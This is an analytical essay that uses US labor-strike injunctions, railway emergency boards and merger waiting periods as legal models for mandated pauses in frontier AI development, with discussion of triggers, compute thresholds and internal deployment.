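# Statutory Cooling-Off Periods as a Model for Mandated Pauses in Frontier AI Development

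## What a cooling-off period is and what it would stop in AI development

A cooling-off period is a fixed time during which people or companies must hold off from something they would otherwise be free to do, so that somebody can bargain, review or repair before they proceed. US law has several, along with related temporary stops. Courts can send strikers back to work for a while. Companies planning a large merger must wait before completing it. Regulators can suspend trading in a share, stop a drug trial or ground a type of aircraft. Which of these laws show how a government could write a temporary stop to frontier AI work, meaning work on models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached?

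Calls for an AI pause go back at least to an open letter of 2023. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement asking the US government to support "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wanted the option to slow down in case the technology outruns the people building it, but did not ask for an immediate stop. Such an option needs a legal form as well as a technical one.

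### The parts of a halt

A "halt" is any such stop, whether a law imposes it or a company chooses it. Every halt has the same few parts, and a drafter who doesn't specify one of them has usually still made a choice about it.

The trigger is the event, measurement or finding that starts the halt. The decision-maker determines that the trigger has occurred, and may be an official, a judge or a company's own board. A halt that starts automatically has no decision-maker. Scope defines which activities must stop and which may continue. Length is how long the halt runs if nobody takes further action. The exit condition is what ends the halt, which may be a date, a decision, a repair or a settlement. Renewal extends the halt past its first term. Whether renewal requires new findings matters a great deal, because a 90-day halt that an official can keep renewing on the old findings may in practice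 have no end. The penalty is the punishment for continuing activities that the halt forbids. If it is smaller than what a company earns by continuing, the company can pay it and still profit.

One energy provision in the U.S. Code sets out most of the terms of a pause in a single sentence. If the President declares a severe energy supply interruption, he or she may forbid any power plant or major fuel-burning installation to use natural gas or petroleum as its primary energy source "for the duration of such interruption". The declared interruption is the trigger, and the President is the decision-maker. The scope is fairly narrow, since a plant that can burn coal may keep running. The exit condition is the end of the shortage, which is workable because people can generally tell whether fuel is arriving.

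A halt on AI work "for the duration of the danger" would be much harder to end. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving the government power to block risky models, but concedes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that officials would have to make contested judgment calls, given the current science of risk assessment. This is one reason to consider halts that end on a set date.

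### Waiting periods and emergency orders

A waiting period starts automatically when a party reaches a defined step. Texas, for instance, makes most couples wait 72 hours between getting a marriage license and holding the ceremony. Nobody has to suspect the couple of anything, and the clerk does not judge whether the marriage is a good idea.

An emergency order starts when an official or a court finds a danger. A health inspector who finds sewage in a restaurant kitchen can close that restaurant immediately, while others nearby stay open. The closed restaurant can reopen only after the owner has fixed the problem and an inspector has checked it again.

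Waiting periods and emergency orders differ mainly in who has to know what, and when. A waiting period requires officials to do little more than track dates, but it delays everyone who reaches the step, including the many who pose no danger. An emergency order spares the harmless cases, but it works only if the official hears about the danger in time and can establish it to the standard the law sets. Either can create a cooling-off period if the length of the delay is fixed.

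Both kinds had been proposed for AI by late 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would be an emergency-order law. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a waiting period that would keep a significantly more capable new model out of AI research for an initial 60 to 90 days.

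A waiting period depends on a clearly marked step, such as the issuing of a dated marriage license, and AI development has fewer such steps than one might expect. A model takes shape over weeks or months, and its developer saves working copies, called checkpoints, along the way. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), lists three possible starting points for the clock: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version that people eventually use. If the clock starts at the first checkpoint, the wait may be over before the model is finished, while starting at the last gives the developer a strong reason to dispute which one was last.

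### The stages a halt could reach

Building a large AI model begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting text. Developers track progress with pretraining loss, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

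Later training, called post-training, turns the raw model into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan explains that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully and honestly at this stage. Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, so a halt triggered by that measure alone could miss a large jump in ability. The heise online article *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific assessment of that name, reports that improvements increasingly come from post-training, so this gap matters more than it used to.

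The next stage is internal use, when the developer uses its own model before release or without releasing it at all. Employees and automated agents running on the model write code with it, partly for ordinary office work and partly for research on the next model. This stage can last a while. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks separate dates for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because staff had access before anyone outside did. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), published in early December by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), reported that Anthropic's newly published charts included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. It also reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest one the public could use.

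Release is the stage outsiders see, when customers get access to a model or the developer publishes its weights. Lawyers tend to call this "deployment." The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. The bill treats a developer's decision to use a model internally separately, so a halt on "deployment" in this sense would let the developer's own staff keep using the model.

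### Training compute

Laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to define which models a halt covers. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, while 10,000 such chips running at full speed would take about 116 days. This measure appeals to drafters partly because a developer can calculate it from its chips and schedule before anyone has tested the model.

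Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Laws on frontier AI have largely assumed that models become more capable through more pretraining, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that companies were already turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer when it answers. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning and other later training toward the total. Even so, 机器之心 reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. That figure includes later training, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, though a commenter there noted that the largest Claude models may still have used more. A trigger set at 10^26 operations would therefore miss many of the models a halt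 might be meant to cover.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI models helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which no system can yet do. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, treats it as a spectrum that runs from mundane help, such as writing code to filter data, to models building models without any human understanding. Developers are already partway along that spectrum. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, while people still chose most of the problems worth working on. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that in November the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast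 with AI's help. For a drafter, internal use is therefore a stage of production, because a model that never reaches a customer can still speed up the development of the next one.

### Why stopping one stage leaves the others running

The stages overlap. While one model is on sale, its successor may be in later training and the one after that in pretraining, with researchers trying out methods for all of them. So halting one stage mostly moves people and chips to the others.

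The simplest case is a halt on release, which delays customers' access to the model but still lets the developer use it for research during the halt.

A halt on pretraining applies earlier in development but may still achieve little by itself. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lifland estimates that such a six-week delay, while research continues, pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from a forecasting model, and Lifland thinks it is a little too low. The delay may have so little effect because researchers can spend the six weeks improving existing models or finding better methods for the delayed run. annawang calls the result an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of improvements that developers can apply all at once when training resumes.

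Barring the newest model from research targets recursive self-improvement directly, but research can continue with older models. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

A developer can pause different stages of AI development separately. In late 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining, delayed the full internal deployment of one model, paused the general release of new models and adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors, as The Straits Times reported.

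A drafter could close the gaps by stopping every stage at once, but much safety work consists of running models and studying what they do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. A halt on all work with these models would stop that research too, unless it made an exception. The waiting period that annawang proposes would allow safety testing throughout.

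### What a halt is for

Whether such an exception is needed depends on what people are supposed to do with the time. A halt can serve three purposes.

A cooling-off period can give the parties time to bargain. They stop what they are doing and try to reach a settlement, and the halt has worked if they reach one. Lifland wants a pause in AI research largely for this reason. The pause would provide time and show China that the US is serious, and the US would then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

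A halt can also give inspectors time to examine a project before it goes ahead. It naturally ends when they make a decision, or when a set term expires without an objection. Inspectors need access to the model and enough days to test it, but they do not need the developer to agree to anything else.

A halt can also allow time for repairs, but a fixed date is then a poor condition for ending it, because the fault may not be fixed by then. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its pretraining delay, according to The Straits Times. Developers can't make some repairs themselves. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* suggests that slower AI development might allow time to improve security around biological laboratories, and no AI company can do that alone.

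Amodei, who favors slowing AI development but opposes stopping it, thinks the early calls for a pause failed because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, which left it unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei now proposes using the time to make models safer, have outside evaluators confirm the work, and let the public deliberate. These purposes call for pauses of different lengths with different conditions for ending them, so a single pause may not suit them all. An examination of either the older laws or the new proposals should ask which of the three purposes an AI pause would serve.

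## Strikes: railway emergency boards and the 80-day injunction, 1926 to today

American labor law has two procedures for delaying a large strike, one for railroads and airlines and one for most other private industry. Both give employers and unions time to bargain while work continues. The disputes they cover span a century, so there is a fairly long record of how the two sides use an enforced pause and what happens when it ends without a deal.

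### The Railway Labor Act

Congress passed the Railway Labor Act in 1926 and extended it to airlines ten years later. Either the union or the employer can propose new contract terms, but the old terms stay in force until both have completed the act's procedure. Until then, the union may not strike and the employer may not impose its own terms.

If direct talks fail, the dispute goes to the National Mediation Board, a federal agency. Mediation has no deadline, and the agency decides when further talks are pointless, so a mediator who fears a strike can keep the parties talking for months or years. When the agency gives up, it offers arbitration. If either side declines, the agency notifies both that mediation has failed, and neither side may change pay, rules or working conditions for another 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service.

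During those 30 days, the President may appoint an emergency board to investigate if a strike threatens to deprive part of the country of essential transportation. The choice is entirely the President's, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Railway Labor Act* points out, and the Act provides no remedy if the President declines. The board has 30 days to report, and conditions stay frozen for another 30 days afterward. Then the workers can strike. So once mediation ends, the law can hold off a strike for about 90 days, unless the parties agree to wait longer. Emergency boards usually recommend settlement terms, which neither side has to accept.

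### The strike wave and the Taft-Hartley Act

The railway law did not cover coal, steel or the docks. Workers in many industries struck in 1945 and 1946 to make up for wartime restraint on pay, and about 4.6 million people took part in 1946 alone. Federal judges had little power to stop them, because Congress had taken most of it away in the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, after decades in which judges had forbidden even peaceful strikes. *Death by Lethal Injunction*, LeRoy and Johnson's 2001 study of the emergency provisions, recounts that many judges had heard no testimony before signing orders that employers' lawyers had drafted.

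Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1946, and the next year Congress passed the Labor Management Relations Act over President Truman's veto. It is usually called the Taft-Hartley Act, after its sponsors, Senator Robert Taft and Representative Fred Hartley. Sections 206 to 210 again let federal courts stop strikes, but only in a national emergency.

Under the U.S. Code's *National emergencies; appointment of board of inquiry by President* (2023), the President can start the process only if he or she believes that an actual or threatened strike or lockout affects an entire industry, or a substantial part of one, and would "imperil the national health or safety". (A lockout is an employer's refusal to let its employees work.) John F. Kennedy, then a congressman, defended this narrow wording in the House, arguing that words like "welfare" and "interest" could cover anything and that the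 law should not reach a strike in the auto industry. As President, Kennedy used the provisions six times.

A board of inquiry then reports the facts and each side's position. Unlike the railway boards, it may not recommend terms. After receiving the report, the President may direct the Attorney General to ask a federal district court for an injunction forbidding the strike or lockout. The court must itself find that the dispute meets the test of scale and danger, and higher courts can review the injunction.

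Once the court issues the injunction, both sides must make every effort to settle, with help from federal mediators, though neither has to accept a mediator's proposal. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunctions during national emergency; adjustment efforts by parties during injunction period*, if the parties have not settled after 60 days, the board reports again and includes the employer's last offer. The National Labor Relations Board then has 15 days to hold a secret ballot of the employees on that offer, and five more to certify the result. The Attorney General must then ask the court to lift the injunction, and the court must agree. A settlement ends the injunction sooner. After the injunction ends, the President must send Congress a full report, with any recommendations.

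The 80-day limit is the sum of periods of 60, 15 and 5 days in these sections, which do not state the total. No official can renew the period. In 1962 a group of Pacific shipowners tested that limit. They argued that a voyage could outlast the injunction and that customers would not send cargo on a ship whose crew might strike halfway. Their crews wanted contracts that left them free to strike after 80 days. A district judge forbade this, which in practice extended the injunction by months. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the judge and held that Congress had set the limit at 80 days, even if it suited shipping badly.

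Congress was less clear about what the delay should achieve. *The Operation of the National Emergency Provisions*, an early study of the law by Rehmus, reports that Hartley mainly wanted to stop John L. Lewis, the leader of the coal miners' union, while Taft wanted to enforce a delay and encourage settlement. A Senate committee expected a settlement to come mostly from public pressure on the parties while the injunction lasted. Almost any injunction that workers obey is a success if the aim is to keep coal moving for 80 days, but the record is weaker if the aim is a settlement.

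### How often Presidents used it, and how often it worked

Published counts disagree on both points, mostly because their authors count different things.

The most detailed official count is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969), which covers 29 disputes between 1947 and 1968. The government asked for an injunction in 25 of them and got one every time. Workers struck at some stage in 23 of those 25 disputes. The parties settled 13 of the 23 within the 80 days, three later without another strike, and seven only after another strike.

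LeRoy and Johnson list 32 disputes through 1978, with injunctions in 27. They report that nine strikes settled only after the cooling-off period had expired, and conclude that roughly 30% of the enjoined strikes went unsettled, which implies the 70% success rate that is sometimes cited. But government figures show that at least 11 enjoined disputes had already missed the deadline by 1968: the ten above, plus an atomic energy dispute at Oak Ridge in 1948, which ended four days after the court lifted its order. In 2002, LeRoy told In These Times (*What's Up on the Docks?*) that roughly half the disputes had not settled during the injunction, which is the better estimate.

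The Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley's National Emergency Provisions* (2023) gives the highest count of uses, 37. It includes every time a President intervened under section 206 through 2002, whether or not a court issued an injunction. Adding the 2002 dispute to LeRoy and Johnson's list makes 33, four fewer than the Research Service's count, and neither source explains the difference. The most likely reason is that some disputes involved several unions, which one author can count as a single dispute and another as several. The Research Service left two such disputes out of its chart of outcomes because the unions in them settled at different stages.

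| Source | Period | What it counts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1947–68 | 29 disputes, 25 with injunctions | 13 of 23 enjoined disputes with strikes settled within 80 days |
| LeRoy and Johnson | 1947–78 | 32 disputes, 27 with injunctions | 9 strikes settled after the period expired |
| Congressional Research Service | 1947–2002 | 37 presidential interventions, with or without injunctions | About half settled; workers went on to strike in 9 |

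The outcomes in the last row are the Research Service's figures as reported in Transport Topics' *Why Biden Says He Won't Invoke Taft-Hartley in Port Strike*.

None of these rates measures what the injunction itself achieved, because some of the parties would have settled anyway and several strikes had gone on for months before a court stepped in. Six of the seven disputes in which workers struck after the injunction were on the Atlantic and Gulf Coast docks. Employers and dockworkers there went through the emergency procedure seven times in about twenty years, until it was almost a regular stage of their bargaining. A 1961 Labor Department study of the steel industry found that if the government offers another way to settle, the parties will nearly always take it instead of settling by themselves.

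The ballot on the employer's last offer did very little. By 1968 officials had held 15 of these votes. Workers rejected the offer in 12, including by 771 to 26 at Oak Ridge, and the other three produced no announced or certified result. Rejection is unsurprising because a worker who votes yes gives up the chance of a better offer a few days later, when the union can strike again. The ballot and its certification take up a quarter of the 80 days. The report to Congress worked no better. By 1968 presidents had submitted a report in only four disputes, although the law requires one whenever a court lifts an injunction.

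### Steel in 1959 and coal in 1978

About 500,000 steelworkers walked out on July 15, 1959, and shut down 85% of American steel production. President Eisenhower waited until October 9 to appoint a board of inquiry. Later that month a federal district court in Pennsylvania forbade the strike and ordered both sides to bargain in good faith (*United States v. United Steelworkers of America*, 1959).

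The union appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that "national health" meant people's physical health, while the government said the phrase included the health of the economy. The union also argued that reopening a few mills would meet the country's defense needs. The Court upheld the injunction because the strike was holding up specific defense projects, which was enough to imperil national safety. LeRoy and Johnson write that the Court accepted the government's reading of "national health," but the Court expressly declined to decide what the phrase meant. It also refused to make the government work out which mills to reopen.

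Justice William O. Douglas dissented, writing that Congress could not have meant to make the judiciary "a rubber stamp for the President." Nobody had found out how much of the industry the military needed. He asked why the court was ordering half a million people back to work if the work of only 5,000 or 10,000 mattered to national safety.

Douglas's criticism of the evidence had merit. The district court expected the strike to leave about three million people idle by the end of December. The Labor Department's steel study later concluded that people usually exaggerate the economic damage from steel strikes, because customers stock up beforehand and the mills catch up afterward. It also cited a Commerce Department analysis that found partial operation could have met defense needs. The procedure leaves little time to examine such questions. In four of the five disputes just before 1969, the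 board of inquiry finished its investigation in less than a day.

Judges very rarely refused the government an injunction. In 1971 the government asked for one against 200 longshoremen in Chicago who were not loading corn and soybeans for export. Judge Abraham Lincoln Marovitz turned it down, finding the case purely economic, with no threat to national defense. This was the first such refusal in the law's 24 years, according to Time's *Decisions*.

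The steel companies and the union settled in January 1960, before the injunction ran out, so the dispute counts as a success for the injunction. But the workers had already been on strike for more than three months when it took effect, and both sides had strong reasons to settle.

The coal strike of 1977–78 went worse for the government. President Carter appointed a board of inquiry on March 6, 1978, three months after the miners had walked out. A judge ordered them back to work under a temporary restraining order, a short-term measure that precedes a full injunction. Most of the miners ignored it. The judge then refused to order the 80-day period, as Fox News (2015) recalled, and the miners approved a new contract about a week later. (LeRoy and Johnson still treat 1978 as the year of the last injunction before 2001, presumably because they count the temporary order.)

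A court can fine a union or jail its leaders, but it can't do much about tens of thousands of workers who stay home. Carter's Secretary of Labor, Ray Marshall, said the main goal had been to restart productive bargaining. The order may have helped with that, but it failed to get coal mined.

### The ports in 2002 and 2024

No President used the provisions again until 2002, after employers locked out West Coast dockworkers. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents shipping lines and terminal operators, accused the dockworkers of a deliberate slowdown that had cut productivity by 60%. It locked them out on September 27, according to the board of inquiry's report, published by the White House (2002). President George W. Bush created the board on October 7, and it held its hearing the same day.

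The administration argued that the shutdown of 29 ports threatened jobs across the country. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld added that the shutdown would hinder the movement of military supplies. On October 8, Judge William Alsup ordered the ports to reopen. "The docks are rotting with perishables," Alsup said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *West Coast Ports Ordered to Reopen*. A week later, both sides agreed to the terms of a longer injunction, which the judge approved.

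The union and the port employers reached a tentative contract in November, about 47 days into the 80-day period, and the court lifted the injunction on December 18. Bush (2002), in *Statement on the West Coast Ports Agreement*, praised the federal mediators for their part. LeRoy had predicted in October that the injunction would do nothing for the negotiations by itself and that the cooling-off period would become a "heating up" period. The two sides settled instead, although we can't tell from one settlement whether the injunction or the mediators brought it about.

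No President has appointed a board of inquiry since, at least through October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The UAW-Automakers Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley's National Emergency Provisions* (2023). A 2015 bill, introduced after a slowdown at the West Coast ports, would have required the President to appoint a board within ten days of a monthly fall of 20% in the value of a coastal region's seaborne imports or exports. Congress did not pass it. The trigger would have relied on a published number instead of the President's opinion, much as a training-compute threshold would for AI.

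In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers struck at 36 ports from Maine to Texas. Manufacturers and retailers asked President Biden to use the Taft-Hartley Act. He refused, even though the strike was slowing relief after Hurricane Helene. He said the port companies had made huge profits since the pandemic and that it was time for them to negotiate. Politics also mattered, since Vice President Harris was running for president with union support.

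The strike lasted three days. The two sides agreed on wages and extended the old contract to January 15, 2025, to bargain over automation and the other remaining issues. This was in effect a voluntary cooling-off period of about 100 days, and they reached a full agreement a week before it ended. The employers had conceded a large raise before the extension began, which they might not have done if a court had ordered everyone back to work on the first day.

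### Whose leverage the injunction takes away

Unions object mainly that an injunction removes the pressure a strike puts on an employer by stopping production immediately. Production resumes, usually on the old terms, and the employer has 80 days to build up stocks. Douglas made the same complaint in 1959, writing that labor was going back to work on terms dictated by the industry. LeRoy and Johnson add that the President's involvement makes a striking union look like a danger to the country, so it loses public sympathy as well as bargaining power.

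Unions objected even in 2002, when the order ended a lockout. Gettelfinger (2002) argued in *Statement of UAW President on Ports Lockout* that there was no need for a court, because the dockworkers had offered to return as soon as the employers unlocked the gates. The timing helps explain the hostility. An 80-day period that began on October 8 would have ended on December 27, when stores would already have had their Christmas goods and the union would have lost its best weeks for a strike.

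Defenders reply that a national strike hurts people who have no part in the bargaining. The White House made this case in 2002, citing jobs and the economy. The injunction only postpones the strike. It doesn't set wages or force anyone to accept an offer, and it binds employers too.

Some of the broader charges against the injunctions are hard to prove. LeRoy and Johnson argue that the injunctions helped cause the long decline of strikes in America, and point to a fall of about 26% in large strikes between 1977 and 1978, when Carter intervened in coal. They call their evidence suggestive, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Stoppages, 1978* attributed that year's drop to a light bargaining schedule, fewer mid-contract disputes, and unemployment in construction.

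The objection about timing is stronger. The Labor Department's steel study supports it, and also found that an injunction removes the pressure on both sides. The study reported that negotiators did little more than repeat their disagreements for most of the 80 days, and began to bargain seriously when the next strike came close. On this account, the approaching end of the halt does more to produce a settlement than the calm during it, which is a reason to be wary of a cooling-off period that officials can easily renew.

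### When the time runs out

If the 80 days pass without a settlement, the union may strike. Congress could still impose terms, but as of 2023 it had never done so in a Taft-Hartley dispute.

Congress had intervened in railroad labor disputes 18 times by November 2022, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Congress Has Intervened 18 Times in Railroad Labor Negotiations* (2022). The Chamber, a business lobby, says Congress acted each time to prevent a strike, though in 1991 it ended a strike by 235,000 rail workers that had already begun. Sometimes Congress has only added time. In 1994 it froze conditions at the Soo Line railroad for four months, and the parties reached a voluntary agreement during that time. At other times it has sent the dispute to binding arbitration.

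In August 2022 an emergency board recommended terms for a rail contract, and in September the railroads and twelve unions reached tentative agreements based on them. Members of four unions rejected the agreements, largely over the lack of paid sick leave. Congress then made the agreements binding on all the railroads and unions, and President Biden signed the resolution on December 2. A separate proposal for seven days of sick leave failed in the Senate. Presidents still appoint these boards, and President Trump appointed one in September 2025 for a dispute at the Long Island Rail Road, under a longer procedure for commuter lines.

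Rehmus (1990) observed in *Emergency Strikes Revisited* that by the 1980s Presidents had almost stopped using emergency procedures outside the railroads, while action by Congress in rail disputes had become relatively common. A railroad that expects Congress to impose the board's terms has little reason to offer more.

The 80-day model fits AI poorly because the two parties to a labor dispute can end it themselves. They know what they disagree about, both lose money while the dispute continues, and a signed contract removes the reason for the halt. Even so, they settled in time in only about half of cases. If a government halts work on a frontier model because the model may be dangerous, there may be no second party to settle with. A developer and a regulator could agree on tests or safeguards, but their agreement would not make the model safe unless the safeguards worked. The developer could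 resume work on day 81 even though the danger might not have changed.

The closest thing to a counterparty in an AI pause is a rival such as China, and Lifland hopes a pause would allow talks with it. But a Taft-Hartley injunction binds both sides, while an American halt would bind only American companies. The Chinese government could keep talking until the halt expired, and its developers would lose nothing by the delay. A pause that companies in both countries had to observe would be closer to the labor model, but the two governments would have to negotiate it first.

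The railway procedure is a better model than Taft-Hartley for a pause that may end without agreement. An emergency board's recommendations give Congress specific terms to enact when the time runs out, as in 2022. A Taft-Hartley board is barred from making recommendations, so after 80 days Congress has only the two sides' statements of position and a failed ballot on the employer's last offer. A law imposing a fixed-term pause on AI work could require the reviewers to publish, before the last day, the conditions under which they think work should resume. Lawmakers could then vote on those conditions even if the developer had agreed to none of them.

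## Merger waiting periods since 1976

Congress created the merger waiting period in 1976 because the government kept learning of harmful mergers too late to do much about them. The period starts when two companies file a form, whereas an 80-day strike injunction starts with a President's judgment that a strike is dangerous. The waiting period therefore applies to about 2,000 deals a year, nearly all of them harmless.

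### Seventeen years to undo one merger

The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but for decades companies could complete a merger without waiting for the government to review it. El Paso Natural Gas was the only company supplying gas to customers in California when Pacific Northwest Pipeline tried to sell its surplus there. El Paso then bought Pacific Northwest. The Justice Department sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give the company up "without delay", but doing so took another ten years. By one estimate, El Paso made $10 million in profit for each year it kept the company.

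Baer (1996), then director of the Bureau of Competition at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), recounted the El Paso case in a speech on the law's twentieth anniversary and argued that the company's conduct was typical. Companies had good reason to close a doubtful deal quickly and quietly, which lawyers called a "midnight merger", and then to fight the lawsuit slowly. From 1956 to 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but asked a court to stop the deal in advance in only 50 of them. When the government won later, it often achieved little, because the buyer had already sold off plants, dismissed managers and merged the rest into its own business. A study by a Professor Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases it covered. Only four remedies succeeded, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed.

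The FTC tried to solve the problem in 1969 by requiring companies to report mergers in advance. The program failed, largely because the agency had no power to make anyone wait. Even when its staff heard of a deal in time, the companies could complete it while the staff were still collecting evidence.

### How the waiting period works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 added a waiting period that antitrust law had lacked, requiring companies to wait before completing certain mergers. It did not change which mergers are illegal.

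Whether the Act covers a deal depends first on the deal's size. The basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026), and it changes each year with gross national product. A deal between that figure and roughly four times as much is covered only if the companies themselves have enough sales or assets. Larger deals are covered regardless of the companies' size. The Act exempts some transactions that rarely threaten competition, such as ordinary purchases of goods and passive investments in up to 10% of a company's voting shares.

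Both companies then notify the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which agree on which of them will investigate if either wants to. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the wait begins when the agencies receive the completed forms and ends on the thirtieth day afterward. For a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers a company's shareholders cash for their stock, the wait begins when the agencies receive the buyer's filing alone and ends on the fifteenth day afterward. The agencies can grant early termination of the wait if they see no problem.

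If the investigating agency sees a possible problem, it can issue a "second request" for further documents and data at any time before the first waiting period ends. The companies then can't close the deal until 30 days after they have substantially complied (10 days for a cash tender offer). Only a federal district court can extend the wait beyond that.

The second waiting period starts only after compliance with the second request, which reversed the incentives of the El Paso era. A company that responds slowly now delays only its own deal, and Baer credited this rule with getting the agencies a level of cooperation they rarely saw in cases brought after closing. Congress also anticipated that the target of a hostile bid might ignore the second request to delay the takeover, so the Act bars courts from extending the waiting period in a tender offer on the ground that the target failed to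 comply.

When the last period ends, the companies may complete the deal unless the agency has persuaded a judge to stop it. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve, which would have combined the only two companies with clinical trials under way for a particular heart device. A court granted a preliminary injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal. In 2025 another court ruled against the FTC over a merger of two makers of medical coatings. The end of the waiting period doesn't mean the agency has approved the deal. The Act preserves the government's right to sue later, although by then the merged companies may be hard to separate.

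Two practices can extend the statutory periods. In "pull and refile", the buyer withdraws its notification as the first 30 days run out and submits it again. This gives the agency another initial period to settle its doubts and may spare the companies a second request. A timing agreement is a contract, made during a second request, that sets a schedule for producing documents and usually commits the companies not to close for some time after they comply. The Justice Department published a new model agreement on July 23, 2026. *A First and a Half Request*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the new model cuts the usual wait after compliance from 90 days to 60, which is still double the statutory 30. Companies accept such terms partly because an agency that feels rushed can go to court instead.

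### One deal, two calendars

Suppose two companies file complete forms on Thursday, September 3, 2026. The thirtieth day is Saturday, October 3, so the period extends to the next business day, Monday, October 5. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may close on Tuesday, October 6.

Now suppose that the Antitrust Division issues a second request on October 5. Full compliance can take three to six months or more, according to the law firm King & Spalding. If these companies need four months, they finish on February 5, 2027. The 30-day wait that follows would end on a Sunday, so it runs through Monday, March 8, and they may close the next day. That is 187 days after they filed, 123 of which they spent answering the second request. A 60-day timing agreement would delay the earliest closing date to April 7.

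Withdrawing and refiling would have been much quicker if it had satisfied the Division. If the buyer had withdrawn its form on October 5 and refiled on October 7, the new waiting period would have ended on November 6.

### How many deals the agencies stop

The latest figures are in the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, which covers the year to September 30, 2025. Companies reported 2,006 deals. The agencies opened initial investigations into about a tenth of them and issued 41 second requests, about one for every 50 deals.

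| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Requests for early termination | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 54 | 1,374 | 1,102 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 2,124 | 417 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 780 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 858 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 911 | 265 |

The agencies acted against 18 deals in fiscal 2025, down from the FTC's count of 32 the previous year. Nobody had reported two of the 18 under the Act. The agencies challenged only five in court. The companies abandoned four others, restructured four, and settled the remaining five by agreeing to conditions, most often the sale of part of the business. Congress designed the waiting period for inspection, but the agencies and companies often use it to bargain. Unlike a union and an employer under an 80-day injunction, they have a legal standard to bargain over, and both can guess how a judge would rule.

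Baer liked to compare El Paso with a case from 1995. Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, wanted to buy half of Kern River, the one pipeline that might have competed with it. FTC staff found that Questar was already cutting prices to keep large customers from switching. The Commission authorized a lawsuit, and the companies dropped the deal, all within months. The two cases are similar enough for a fair comparison, but Baer was defending a program that the FTC ran, and one good outcome doesn't show how often the wait changes the result. A later change in the size threshold provided better evidence.

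### Acting merged before the wait is over

A buyer can violate the Act without formally closing the deal early if it starts running the other company during the waiting period. Lawyers call this "gun-jumping".

The FTC brought such a case on January 7, 2025, against three oil companies. Verdun Oil had agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. According to the complaint, EP let Verdun and XCL Resources, which had the same management, take over significant parts of its daily operations before the deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay a $5.6 million civil penalty, and a court entered the final judgment in February 2026.

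That penalty was 0.4% of the purchase price. The maximum in fiscal 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $19 million for a full year's violation, which is small compared with a deal worth billions. Penalties for repeated violations can add up, though. In a pending case, the government alleges that the investment firm KKR altered or withheld documents in some filings and skipped others altogether, and the maximum penalty exceeds $650 million.

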